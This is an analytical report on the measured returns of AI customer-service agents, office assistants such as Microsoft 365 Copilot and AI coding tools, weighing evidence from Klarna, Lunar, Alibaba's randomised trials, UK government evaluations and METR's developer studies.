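Leggett described Klarna as "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". In this reading, the company wanted to look efficient before its stock market listing, so it cut costs too far, lost workers who knew its customers' problems, and had to bring people back when the service got worse. Siemiatkowski's admission supports much of this. Klarna also had reason to advertise its savings, because it was preparing to sell shares and he had told OpenAI's chief executive that he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig".

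But Klarna never relied on AI alone. More than 2,000 outsourced workers remained after the launch, and Siemiatkowski had already said in 2024 that customers should have the option of speaking to a person. Klarna also kept the agent after its admission. WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary based on Klarna's annual report and press releases, reports that the agent handles 80% of customer service chats, up from two-thirds at the launch. On this evidence, Klarna seems to have adjusted its approach rather than reversed it, improving its human service while automating more of the simple requests.

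The return on the adjusted system is harder to judge. The agent has probably saved Klarna money, since it has handled most chats for more than two years and the company keeps expanding its use. But nearly all the figures come from Klarna, and the size of the return depends on costs that the company left out of its savings claim. The hours that human staff now work, including staff on flexible terms, would show how much of the original saving Klarna gave up to restore quality.

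### Lunar

Lunar, a Danish online bank, reports a similar level of automation and has not publicly retreated from it. Its technology chief, Rolf Njor Jensen, says in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) that 80% of customer sessions end without a handover to a person. Lunar does not train its own models, but it keeps updating the documents the AI draws its answers from. Staff handle complex cases and check for money laundering, and customers must approve larger payments themselves. Jensen presents the system as a way to free up employees' time rather than to replace them.

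In the bank's own measurements, 70% of the sessions that the AI completes without handing over to a person receive the top rating, which Jensen says is higher than when people answered everything. But the old average included the difficult cases. If staff used to get the top rating in 75% of the easier sessions and 40% of the rest, their average was 68%, and the AI could beat it while doing worse than staff on the easier sessions. Some sessions may also have ended without a handover because the customer gave up. Lunar's results are evidence that customers accept the service, but Jensen gave Andersen no figure for costs or savings, so they don't show whether it saves more than it costs.

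## Controlled trials of AI help in service and office work

In a randomised trial, other changes at the company affect workers with and without the tool about equally, so they don't distort the result as they can in a before-and-after comparison. Most of this research concerns assistants rather than agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the best-known productivity studies all tested tools that complete text or hold a conversation.

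The usual starting point is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), a study that was not fully randomised. It followed 5,172 support workers at a business software company that introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Managers chose who got the assistant and when, so the researchers compared workers who had it with colleagues who did not have it yet. Access raised issues resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Less skilled workers resolved 30% more, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant may have helped less skilled workers most because its developers had given extra weight in training to chats by top performers.

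### Alibaba's assistant for service workers

Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company, ran a larger test and chose at random which workers got an AI assistant. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied workers who answer chats about refunds, returns and similar problems on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace. For four weeks in January and February 2024, 2,895 workers had access to the assistant and 3,045 did not. All had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the worker could send with one click, edit or ignore.

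The table gives the effect of having access. The 95% intervals are worked out from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of access | 95% interval | Estimated effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −10.0% to −5.7% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −2.1% to −0.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.01 to +0.08 | +0.18 |
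| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −2.2 to −0.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | −0.4 to +0.4 points | 0.0 points |

The last column shows the estimated effect of a worker going from never using the suggestions to using one in every chat. Its figures are larger because workers used a suggestion in only 29% of their chats on an average day.

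Access to the assistant saved about three seconds in identifying the problem and five seconds over a chat of nearly eight minutes. A before-and-after comparison would have suggested a much larger benefit, because workers with the assistant had 5% shorter chats and ratings 0.11 points higher during the trial than in the four weeks before it. Those averages weight workers somewhat differently from the table, but most of the improvement probably had causes other than the assistant.

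Customers were a little happier, but they were no less likely to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not change Alibaba's procedures, which determine what a worker may offer. For example, it could help a worker explain the refund rules faster, but the worker still could not grant a refund that the rules exclude.

Customers also seem to have put in less effort. With full use of the assistant, they would send about 0.1 fewer pictures per chat, compared with an average of 0.9, write slightly shorter messages, and reply more often with brief confirmations such as "okay". But they did not answer measurably faster, and the workers spent about as much time typing as before.

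### Weaker and stronger workers

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into five equal groups by their pre-trial customer ratings. In the lowest group, access to AI help raised ratings by 0.81 points (95% interval 0.70 to 0.93) and shortened chats by 5.7%. In the highest group, ratings fell by 0.28 points, and the share of customers who returned with the same problem rose by 0.9 percentage points.

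The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted how the best workers divided their attention among the two or three chats that Taobao's workers handle at once. Ni and colleagues estimate that full use of the assistant would make the best workers spend 27% more time away from a chat while writing in others, although this result is only weakly significant (p < 0.1). These workers would also take 9% longer to reply, and the share of their customers returning within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points. The delays appeared in the later stages of the chat, after the assistant had made its suggestions.

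The data gave little support to other explanations. The top group handled similar kinds of problems to the other groups and did not have more chats open at once than comparable workers without the assistant. It also used the suggestions in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the bottom group. Even so, Ni and colleagues do not regard disruption as proven.

Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact. A worker's average rating over four weeks depends partly on luck, so the lowest-rated workers tend to improve afterwards and the highest-rated tend to slip, with or without AI. The researchers' model adjusts for each worker's usual level and for daily changes common to everyone, but apparently not for a separate trend in each group. Their estimates are also close to the raw changes among workers who had the assistant. Ratings rose by 0.80 points in the bottom group, almost exactly the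 estimated effect, and fell by 0.16 in the top group. The real differences between groups could therefore be considerably smaller than estimated. This problem does not affect the averages in the table.

Other studies, including Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of support staff, also found that AI helped less skilled workers more. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a trial by the economist Ali Merali with 300 translators, found that AI saved lower-skilled translators four times as much time as higher-skilled ones. A company that pays for AI per user may therefore get more from licences for new staff than for its best performers. However, Alibaba's trial is weak evidence about experienced staff, because even its top group had less than a year's experience.

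### An AI agent that answers customers itself

In August 2024 Alibaba tested software that wrote to customers directly while a worker supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers, 302 of whom were randomly assigned to supervise the agent. The agent handled only standard problems, about 6% of all chats, and the same workers answered the rest themselves. The control group answered all their chats themselves.

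On the standard problems, chats were about 15% shorter (95% interval 10% to 21%). The paper's figure is 16.8%, which is a coefficient from a logarithmic model taken directly as a percentage. The 15% here and the durations below are converted from the model's coefficients. Ratings fell by 0.41 points (95% interval 0.19 to 0.63). The share of customers who came back rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, although an analysis by hour instead of by day found a significant increase. The trial is a fairer test than Klarna's comparison of its agent with human staff, because workers in both groups received the same kinds of request.

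The agent finished 35% of its chats without help from staff. These chats were about 48% shorter than similar ones handled by staff and did not lead to more repeat contacts, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues think the lower ratings were probably due to the agent's communication style.

In another 44% of chats, monitoring software alerted the supervisor because the problem was beyond the agent's abilities. Customers were then as satisfied as with staff alone, but the chats took about 21% longer. Results were worst in the 9% of chats where the software alerted the supervisor only after detecting frustration or doubt. These chats took about 50% longer, ratings fell by 0.93 points, and repeat contacts rose by six percentage points. Workers also put less effort into these chats, sending fewer messages and proposing fewer solutions. The damage was smaller when supervisors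 stepped in on their own initiative, which they usually did earlier in the chat.

Workers who supervised the agent switched away less often from the chats they answered themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. An evaluation limited to the agent's own chats would have missed this improvement in the other 94%. Across all chats, the average length fell by about 3% and ratings did not change significantly.

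### Consultants, data analysts and managers

After his study of translators, Merali ran a trial of other office work. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), he recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform, and randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of 13 models. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable task and another $15 if an expert graded it at least five out of seven.

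Merali calls a task agentic if it requires several steps and outside tools. The four agentic tasks included finding figures in two long reports by the International Monetary Fund and drawing up a project timetable in a spreadsheet. The five non-agentic tasks were mainly analysis and writing, such as choosing a steel supplier from a table of prices and delivery records. The term describes only the task. Participants used ordinary chatbots with little or no access to tools, so they had to open the documents and build the timetable themselves.

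AI raised basic earnings by $0.83 a minute on non-agentic tasks (95% interval about $0.41 to $1.25) and by $0.18 on agentic tasks, where the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). The p-value implies a 95% interval for agentic tasks from a loss of about $0.32 to a gain of about $0.67, so a useful benefit is still possible. The difference between the two gains is of borderline significance (p = 0.050). With bonuses included, the gains were $1.58 on non-agentic tasks and $0.34 on agentic tasks.

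These amounts are payments in an experiment, and they overstate how much working time AI saved. Basic earnings per minute are $15 divided by the minutes spent, so a few very fast workers can pull up the average. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes without AI, earning $0.50 a minute. With AI, one takes six minutes and the other takes 50. Their average time falls by only 7%, but their average earnings per minute nearly triple, to $1.40.

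Something similar seems to have happened in the trial. Across all tasks, AI cut the average time by 143 seconds out of roughly 27 minutes, with a 95% interval from a saving of about six minutes to a loss of more than one minute. The average saving was about 171 seconds on non-agentic tasks and 105 on agentic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An employer who pays by the hour would care more about these averages than about earnings per minute. The evidence that AI improved quality is stronger. Grades rose by 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. Most of that improvement came on non-agentic tasks, though the difference between the two kinds of task could also be due to chance.

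The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5, according to Merali's summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2026). The results therefore cover models from 2023 to 2025, and even the newest is more than a year old. In the trial, each year of model progress cut the time for non-agentic tasks by about 11%. For agentic tasks, the estimated cut was about 5%, and the true effect could be zero.

Access to tools may matter more than a better model in the same chat interface. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes office agents that create and edit documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Unlike the chatbots in Merali's trial, such an agent could build the project timetable itself. Merali acknowledges that his design may underestimate what AI can do on agentic tasks. A new trial would have to count both the time people save and the time they spend checking the agent's work.

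Stronger models may also bring less than a buyer expects if employees don't use them well. For the non-agentic tasks, Merali had experts grade answers that the models produced on their own. The best models averaged more than six out of seven, but people using AI averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. People apparently made the strongest models' answers worse. But the averages for individual models are noisy, and a reader of Merali's summary objected that the finding that people's scores didn't rise with stronger models depended heavily on two outlying models.

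### From a gain per task to profit

Merali paid for every acceptable task, whereas a consulting firm needs clients who want more reports or will pay more for better ones. Customer service usually has no extra output to sell, because the number of requests depends on how many customers have a problem. None of the five groups in Alibaba's trial of the assistant handled significantly more chats a day than its control group, and the lowest-rated workers handled slightly fewer.

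The saving then has to come from paying for fewer hours. Taobao received about 400,000 requests a day for this kind of chat. Five seconds saved on each, divided by the 2.7 chats a worker typically had open, comes to about 200 hours of work a day, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Using the assistant in every chat might save about 100 shifts a day, still a very small share for a company with about 38,000 service workers.

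Alibaba would not automatically keep even that saving. Wang and colleagues report that it paid workers by the chat, and that those supervising the AI agent received the same basic pay whether they or the agent answered. Shorter chats therefore did not change the labour cost per chat. To lower it, Alibaba would have to reduce the rate or stop assigning a worker to every chat. The second option would remove the supervision that preserved quality when the agent could not solve a problem.

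A company that pays by the hour can save more directly. If its staff resolve 15% more issues per hour, as in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the same number of issues takes 13% fewer hours. But the researchers had no data on whether the company cut hours or on what happened to wages. They found that fewer new workers left, which could be a separate saving. They cite industry estimates that replacing a support worker in the United States costs $10,000 to $20,000.

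The price of the tool determines how much of the saving remains. If a support worker costs $10 an hour and resolves two issues an hour, each issue costs $5. At 2.3 issues an hour, each costs about $4.35, a saving of $0.65. A tool that costs $0.25 per issue then returns about 160% if managers cut all the freed hours, but loses 13% if they cut only a third of them. Alibaba's assistant saved much less time per chat. At an assumed labour cost of $5 an hour, five seconds of a chat are worth about a quarter of a cent, so the assistant would have to cost less than that per chat to pay for itself through time savings alone.

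Merali's forecast for the whole economy assumes that running the models costs a negligible amount compared with professional wages. That is reasonable for a chatbot that helps a consultant with a half-hour task, but less so for support work, where each request costs little to handle, or for agents that use many times more tokens than a chat.

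## Microsoft 365 Copilot in the British government

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI tool built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In late 2024 the British government gave it to about 20,000 civil servants, and three government bodies later published evaluations. One of these bodies reported that staff saved 26 minutes a day. Another, which had taken part in the same trial, found no robust evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive. The evaluations also recorded how many of the licences were in use.

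### From assistant to agent

The civil servants mostly used Copilot as an assistant. It summarised meetings, drafted emails and answered questions, drawing on documents that the user had permission to open. Microsoft introduced agents partway through the trial, too late for the evaluators to include them.

The British findings concern an older, simpler version of Copilot, which by 2026 could do much more by itself. Benzinga's *Microsoft's Copilot Just Crossed 30 Million Paid Seats* (2026) reports that in July Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Copilot was evolving from a chat assistant into autonomous agents. One of these, Copilot Cowork, carries out multi-step and recurring tasks. Bishop's *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a new version in September added coding and always-on agents. Copilot can also operate Microsoft's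 Edge browser to reach websites and programs it isn't directly connected to.

### Two evaluations of the same trial

The Government Digital Service, the government's central digital team, organised the Copilot trial across 12 public bodies from October to December 2024. Its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), uses a survey of users taken towards the end of the trial and usage data from Microsoft's dashboard. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12, also ran its own study of its 1,000 licences. For that study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept a diary of every task they used Copilot for in one week.

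| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000, about 70% of them for volunteers |
| Main evidence | 7,115 survey replies, usage data on 14,500 people, five focus groups | 300 diaries, interviews with 19 people, 11 observed sessions |
| Active users | About 80% in a month | 64% in an average week, 30% on an average working day |
| Most used in | Teams (up to 71% of licence holders in a month) | Word, Teams and Outlook (about 10–15% each per day) |
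| Less used in | Excel (up to 23%) and PowerPoint (up to 24%) | Excel and PowerPoint (at most 7% each per day) |
| Reported time saved | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours for drafting a document to minus 0.6 hours for scheduling |
| Slower or worse | Weak on complex or nuanced material; the survey did not measure lost time | Scheduling and making images took longer; data analysis and slides were worse in observed sessions |
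| Cost | No figure published | Value-for-money assessment not published |

The figures for active users differ mainly because their definitions differ. The Government Digital Service counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days, so someone who tried it once and gave up could count as active for a month. The Department for Business and Trade used a stricter weekly measure, and its figure of 64% is still well above the 40% in the invented example of a 1,000-seat firm. But its licence holders averaged only 72 actions each over the three months, or just over one per working day.

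### How staff arrived at the minutes

The Government Digital Service asked people to choose a range for the time they saved each day. It took the middle of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, which probably understates the savings of the heaviest users. However, the lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so nobody could report that Copilot had slowed them down.

Respondents also seem to have used Copilot more than other licence holders did. Of the respondents, 82% said they used it at least several times a week, whereas only about 80% of licence holders used it even once a month. If non-respondents saved half as much time as respondents, the average saving across all 20,000 licences would be about 18 minutes.

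At the Department for Business and Trade, staff estimated how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. The department then corrected these estimates by counting the time spent as a loss if someone did not use Copilot's output, or did a task only because Copilot was available. The second correction may be too harsh, because a summary that nobody would otherwise have written can still be useful.

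These corrections turned an apparent saving of 1.5 hours on making an image into a loss of half an hour, and cut the estimated saving on presentations from 0.8 hours to zero. The Government Digital Service made no such corrections, which may be why it reported savings of 19 minutes on presentations and nine minutes on tasks such as scheduling meetings.

The two evaluations nevertheless agree closely on the total. Weighting the corrected savings by how often staff recorded each task gives about two hours a week for each person who returned a diary, or roughly 25 minutes a day. This saving is also close to the nine hours a month in Forrester's model for most licence holders. Civil servants gave similar estimates in a survey and in a diary, but both methods rely on them guessing how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

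### What happened when researchers watched

The department's researchers checked the diaries by giving short fictional tasks to six people with Copilot and five without. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. The table converts the diary estimates to minutes.

| Task | Diary saving before corrections | Diary saving after corrections | Average time with and without Copilot | Quality out of 5, with and without |
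|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 120 minutes | 36 minutes | 25 and 21 minutes | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | 48 minutes | 0 minutes | 11 and 19 minutes | 1 and 2 |
| Summarising reports | 96 minutes | 48 minutes | 13 and 42 minutes | 4 and 3 |
| Writing an email | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 7.5 and 7.7 minutes | 4.7 and 3.5 |

Copilot users summarised two reports much faster and better than people without it. The diary writers believed Copilot saved them a lot of time on data analysis, but in the observed sessions people using it were slower and did worse work. Copilot users also finished slides sooner, which an employer measuring only time would count as a success, but their slides scored only 1.5 out of five for accuracy, compared with five for slides made without it.

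The 12-minute estimate for emails is more than 50 times the observed difference of 13 seconds, though the department considered the two similar because both were small. Emails were the second most common use in staff diaries, with 167 recorded, so errors of this kind could noticeably inflate the total.

The sessions had only eleven participants, and two or three people in each group did each task, so one skilled Excel user could reverse a result. The tasks also had to fit into an hour, which excluded the long documents on which Copilot might save the most time. The sessions give good reason to distrust the diary figures for particular tasks, but they were too small and short to produce more reliable ones.

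### From saved time to productivity

Colleagues without a Copilot licence told the Department for Business and Trade that they had not noticed higher productivity among those who had one. Some users said they spent the time they saved on more strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunch. The department concluded that it had no robust evidence of a productivity gain. This does not rule out a gain, because the department also said that productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it.

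The Government Digital Service could not establish how people used the time either. Microsoft nonetheless advertised a saving of 26 minutes a day, or "almost 2 weeks per year", as "less time on admin, more time delivering what matters".

The licence could pay for itself even if staff greatly overestimated the time they saved. At the list price of $30 a month, a seat costs about $7 a week, or about eight minutes of work at $50 an hour. If training, support and other costs triple that, as they roughly do in Forrester's model, the employer needs 25 minutes of useful time per seat each week, about a fifth of what the diary writers reported. A department would still lose money on anyone who rarely opened the program.

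### A later evaluation with a comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared staff who had Copilot with staff who did not. The department gave licences to 3,549 office employees between October 2024 and March 2025, then surveyed 1,716 of them and 2,535 colleagues without a licence. After adjusting for job, personal characteristics and interest in AI, its analysts estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

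The estimates for two of those tasks, 26 minutes for finding information and 25 for writing emails, add up to more than 19 minutes. The 19-minute figure therefore cannot be a simple total, and it may not measure the same thing as the 26-minute figure in the cross-government survey.

The comparison group is an improvement, but licences went to volunteers and people their colleagues nominated, and the adjustment can remove only differences the survey measured. All the outcomes were again self-reported, and the department had no figures from before the trial.

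In April 2025, after the trial, the department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot without access to internal data. The benefit of a paid seat is now only what it adds to the free version, which can also draft an email or answer a general question.

### How many people have a seat and use it

Copilot has sold much faster since the trial. Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats in January 2026, 20 million in April and 30 million in July. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) put the number of paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million in October, so about 6% of them had Copilot if the July count still held. *'Nature is healing'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, declined in December to give a newer count. Many customers pay 20% to 40% less than the list price, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises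 Microsoft's customers.

It is harder to find out how many people with paid seats use Copilot. *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) cites surveys of large companies that put weekly use at 20% to 30% of paid seats, or four to six million people when Microsoft had sold 20 million seats. At list price, an employer with that level of use pays $100 to $150 a month for each weekly user. Use was much higher in the British trial, perhaps because most of the licence holders for whom we know the selection method were volunteers.

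Microsoft's own figures are more favourable. Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that daily users rose by nearly 50% in the quarter to September and more than fivefold in a year, though Microsoft did not say how many users there were. Seats had risen by 50% in the previous quarter, so much of the growth in users could come from new buyers rather than from people who had previously ignored Copilot. UC Today's *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* relays another of Nadella's claims, but that comparison does not show what share of licence holders never use the product. A company deciding whether to renew should ask for that share among its own staff.

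### Why people stop using it

Some of the early interest in the British trial came from novelty. At the Department for Business and Trade, half of the licence holders used Copilot on 8 October 2024, compared with 30% on an average working day. Across government, use in Word and Outlook peaked and then fell before the trial ended, although the Christmas holidays probably contributed to the fall. Some people saw little point in learning a tool they would lose after three months.

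Staff in legal and policy work told the Department for Business and Trade that Copilot helped with simple tasks but could not handle text in which every word mattered. Parekh (2026), writing in the newsletter *AI*, reports that corporate customers in 2025 found Copilot buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint.

An assistant is also less useful if it cannot reach the information a task requires. British users asked for tools that connected to their departments' own systems. Those who tried Copilot's early agents said it was hard to tell which documents in a folder an answer had come from, which makes the answer slow to check. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nadella privately worried that Copilot was worse than Google's Gemini at connecting to other applications.

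Distrust kept people from using Copilot even when it might have helped. In the department's diaries, 22% of respondents said they had seen it present false information as fact. Others were unsure whether they could enter sensitive material, and one admitted being "more hesitant to use it than I should have been". Some objected to AI's effect on the environment. People also used Copilot less if their manager or colleagues disapproved.

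Lack of skill is another common explanation. IT executives told The Information that many employees were not good at using Copilot's features. In the cross-government trial, the professions least familiar with AI reported smaller savings. However, people may become familiar with a tool because it suits their work, so training might not produce the same savings for everyone.

Finally, employees may prefer other AI tools. Moneywise cites a Recon Analytics survey of more than 150,000 Americans with paid AI subscriptions. Where Copilot was the only tool available at work, 68% used it. Where workers could also use ChatGPT, 18% chose Copilot, and where they had Gemini as well, 8% did. These figures come from different groups of workers, and the survey ended in January 2026, before Microsoft's latest changes. The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reported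 in November that Anthropic's Claude, a newer rival, looked less threatening in Microsoft's internal data than investors had feared.

### Training and a better product

Microsoft now pays for some customers' training. The City of Raleigh in North Carolina got this help when it bought about 200 seats. A consultant told The Information that Microsoft has committed tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to some large buyers. Neither the city nor Microsoft said how much the training raised use.

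The Department for Business and Trade found that people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it and more likely to recommend it. Attending the department's own training sessions made little difference, and users described them as too general for their jobs. But people who already liked Copilot would naturally spend more time experimenting with it. A randomised trial of training could test whether self-teaching itself raises satisfaction.

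Training cannot fix a product that does a task badly, and Microsoft has also tried to improve Copilot by adding Anthropic's models and merging separate versions of the product. Andreou told his staff that Copilot had to "earn the right to exist", according to CXM's *Copilot Now Has to Earn Its Keep, Microsoft Tells Staff* (2026). He says engagement changes within two weeks when the product gets better, and Microsoft reported that user satisfaction rose nearly 20% in the quarter to September. The company has not published the data behind these claims. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, still said in December that almost everyone he talked to got little value from Copilot, though he was promoting a competing product.

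### Moving seats to people who use them

In the cross-government trial, about 20% of licence holders were inactive over a month. If that held for all 20,000 licences, 4,000 were idle, with a combined list price of $120,000 a month. An employer can reassign an idle licence to someone on a waiting list, which would leave the bill unchanged but could raise the benefit. If nobody wants it, the employer can save the money only by buying fewer licences at renewal.

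To reassign idle seats, an employer needs to know which ones are idle. The Department for Business and Trade obtained dashboard data for groups, not individuals, so it could not tell whether the same people were inactive every week. Someone who doesn't use Copilot for a month may also have been ill or on leave. And if employees know they will lose an idle seat, some may open Copilot now and then just to keep it, much as leaderboards for heavy users can encourage pointless use. Neither of the 2025 evaluations measured the effect of reassigning seats.

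Choosing roles carefully could prevent some of the waste. Users at the department thought Copilot best suited to jobs with a lot of administration or documents, such as human resources and communications, but only 13 were interviewed. The department's statistical tests found that neurodivergent staff were more likely to recommend Copilot, and people with dyslexia or hearing loss described benefits that average time saved doesn't measure. An employer that gave licences only to the busiest departments might overlook these staff.

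### Paying for Copilot Cowork by use

Microsoft charges for Copilot Cowork by use, on top of the monthly fee for each seat. The usage charge is zero for idle users but can be large for heavy ones.

Spending limits can contain that risk. Millward reports that from 1 December 2026 Microsoft switched on usage-based billing by default for Copilot licences sold to smaller businesses, with a limit of 4,000 credits per user each month. Customers can lower the limit to zero. If a credit costs one cent, the default allows $40 per user each month, more than the list price of a large firm's seat. A business with 100 users that kept the default could spend up to $4,000 a month on top of its licences.

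The number of customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September, which shows that companies are willing to try Copilot's agents. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects office customers to take up credit-based pricing more slowly than software developers did. To work out a return, companies would have to record what each task cost, whether anyone used the result, and how long an employee spent checking it.

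## METR's trials of AI coding tools

Programming is easier to measure than most office work, because software teams keep a dated record of almost every change they make. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has run two experiments on whether AI speeds programmers up. In the first, from early 2025, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. The second, which began in August 2025, suggests that AI makes developers faster, but so many were unwilling to work without AI that METR considers the result unreliable.

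### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task.

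The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, and typically recorded their screens.

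Earlier studies often counted lines of code or code changes. These counts can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes longer code or developers split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before learning whether they could use AI for it.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been small. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers corrected for this using the developers' forecasts.

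### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%. By that estimate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 48 minutes with it, but the measured result implies 71 minutes. An employer who relied on the developers' impressions would have thought AI was saving time when it was slowing them down. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut in time and machine learning specialists 38%.

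The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They misjudged only how AI would affect their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. But they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

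### Which companies the result applies to

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge of how each project worked. Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to be the reason, since developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount. The researchers warn against relying on any one explanation, because a trial with 16 people is too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

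The trial resembles the work of long-serving programmers maintaining a company's old system, but not that of a start-up writing a new product or a programmer who joined last month. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains in those last two cases. They also expected more reliable models to speed up even the developers in their trial, so the 19% slowdown describes the tools of early 2025 and is a poor guide to an agent bought at the end of 2026.

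### The 2026 follow-up

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR again decided at random whether a developer could use AI for each task. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
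|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates show a speed-up with AI, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than estimated, because developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to take part. Some declined because they did not want to do half of their work without AI.

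Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", and explained that the same work would take 20 hours by hand.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on five of them and by 60% on the other five, so all ten take 6.5 hours instead of 10, a saving of 35%. If she submits only the first five to the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

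Other problems made the data harder to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR concluded that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only "very weak evidence" of how much more. The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they valued the tools, but not how much time the tools saved, because participants in the first trial also believed that AI was helping while it slowed them down.

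METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that developers cannot choose themselves. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part.

### What newer evidence says about agents

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though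 it adds little to the project.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

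The models have kept improving since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found from METR's tests of public models that the models' abilities were also getting harder to measure. Companies can therefore expect today's agents to do more than those in either trial, but they cannot use METR's experiments to estimate the size of the gain.

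### More merged code at firms using Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago measured output rather than time in a study of tens of thousands of Cursor users. He counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers have accepted into a project. Companies merged 39% more of them after Cursor made its agent the default, according to *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Cursor's president, Schulz.

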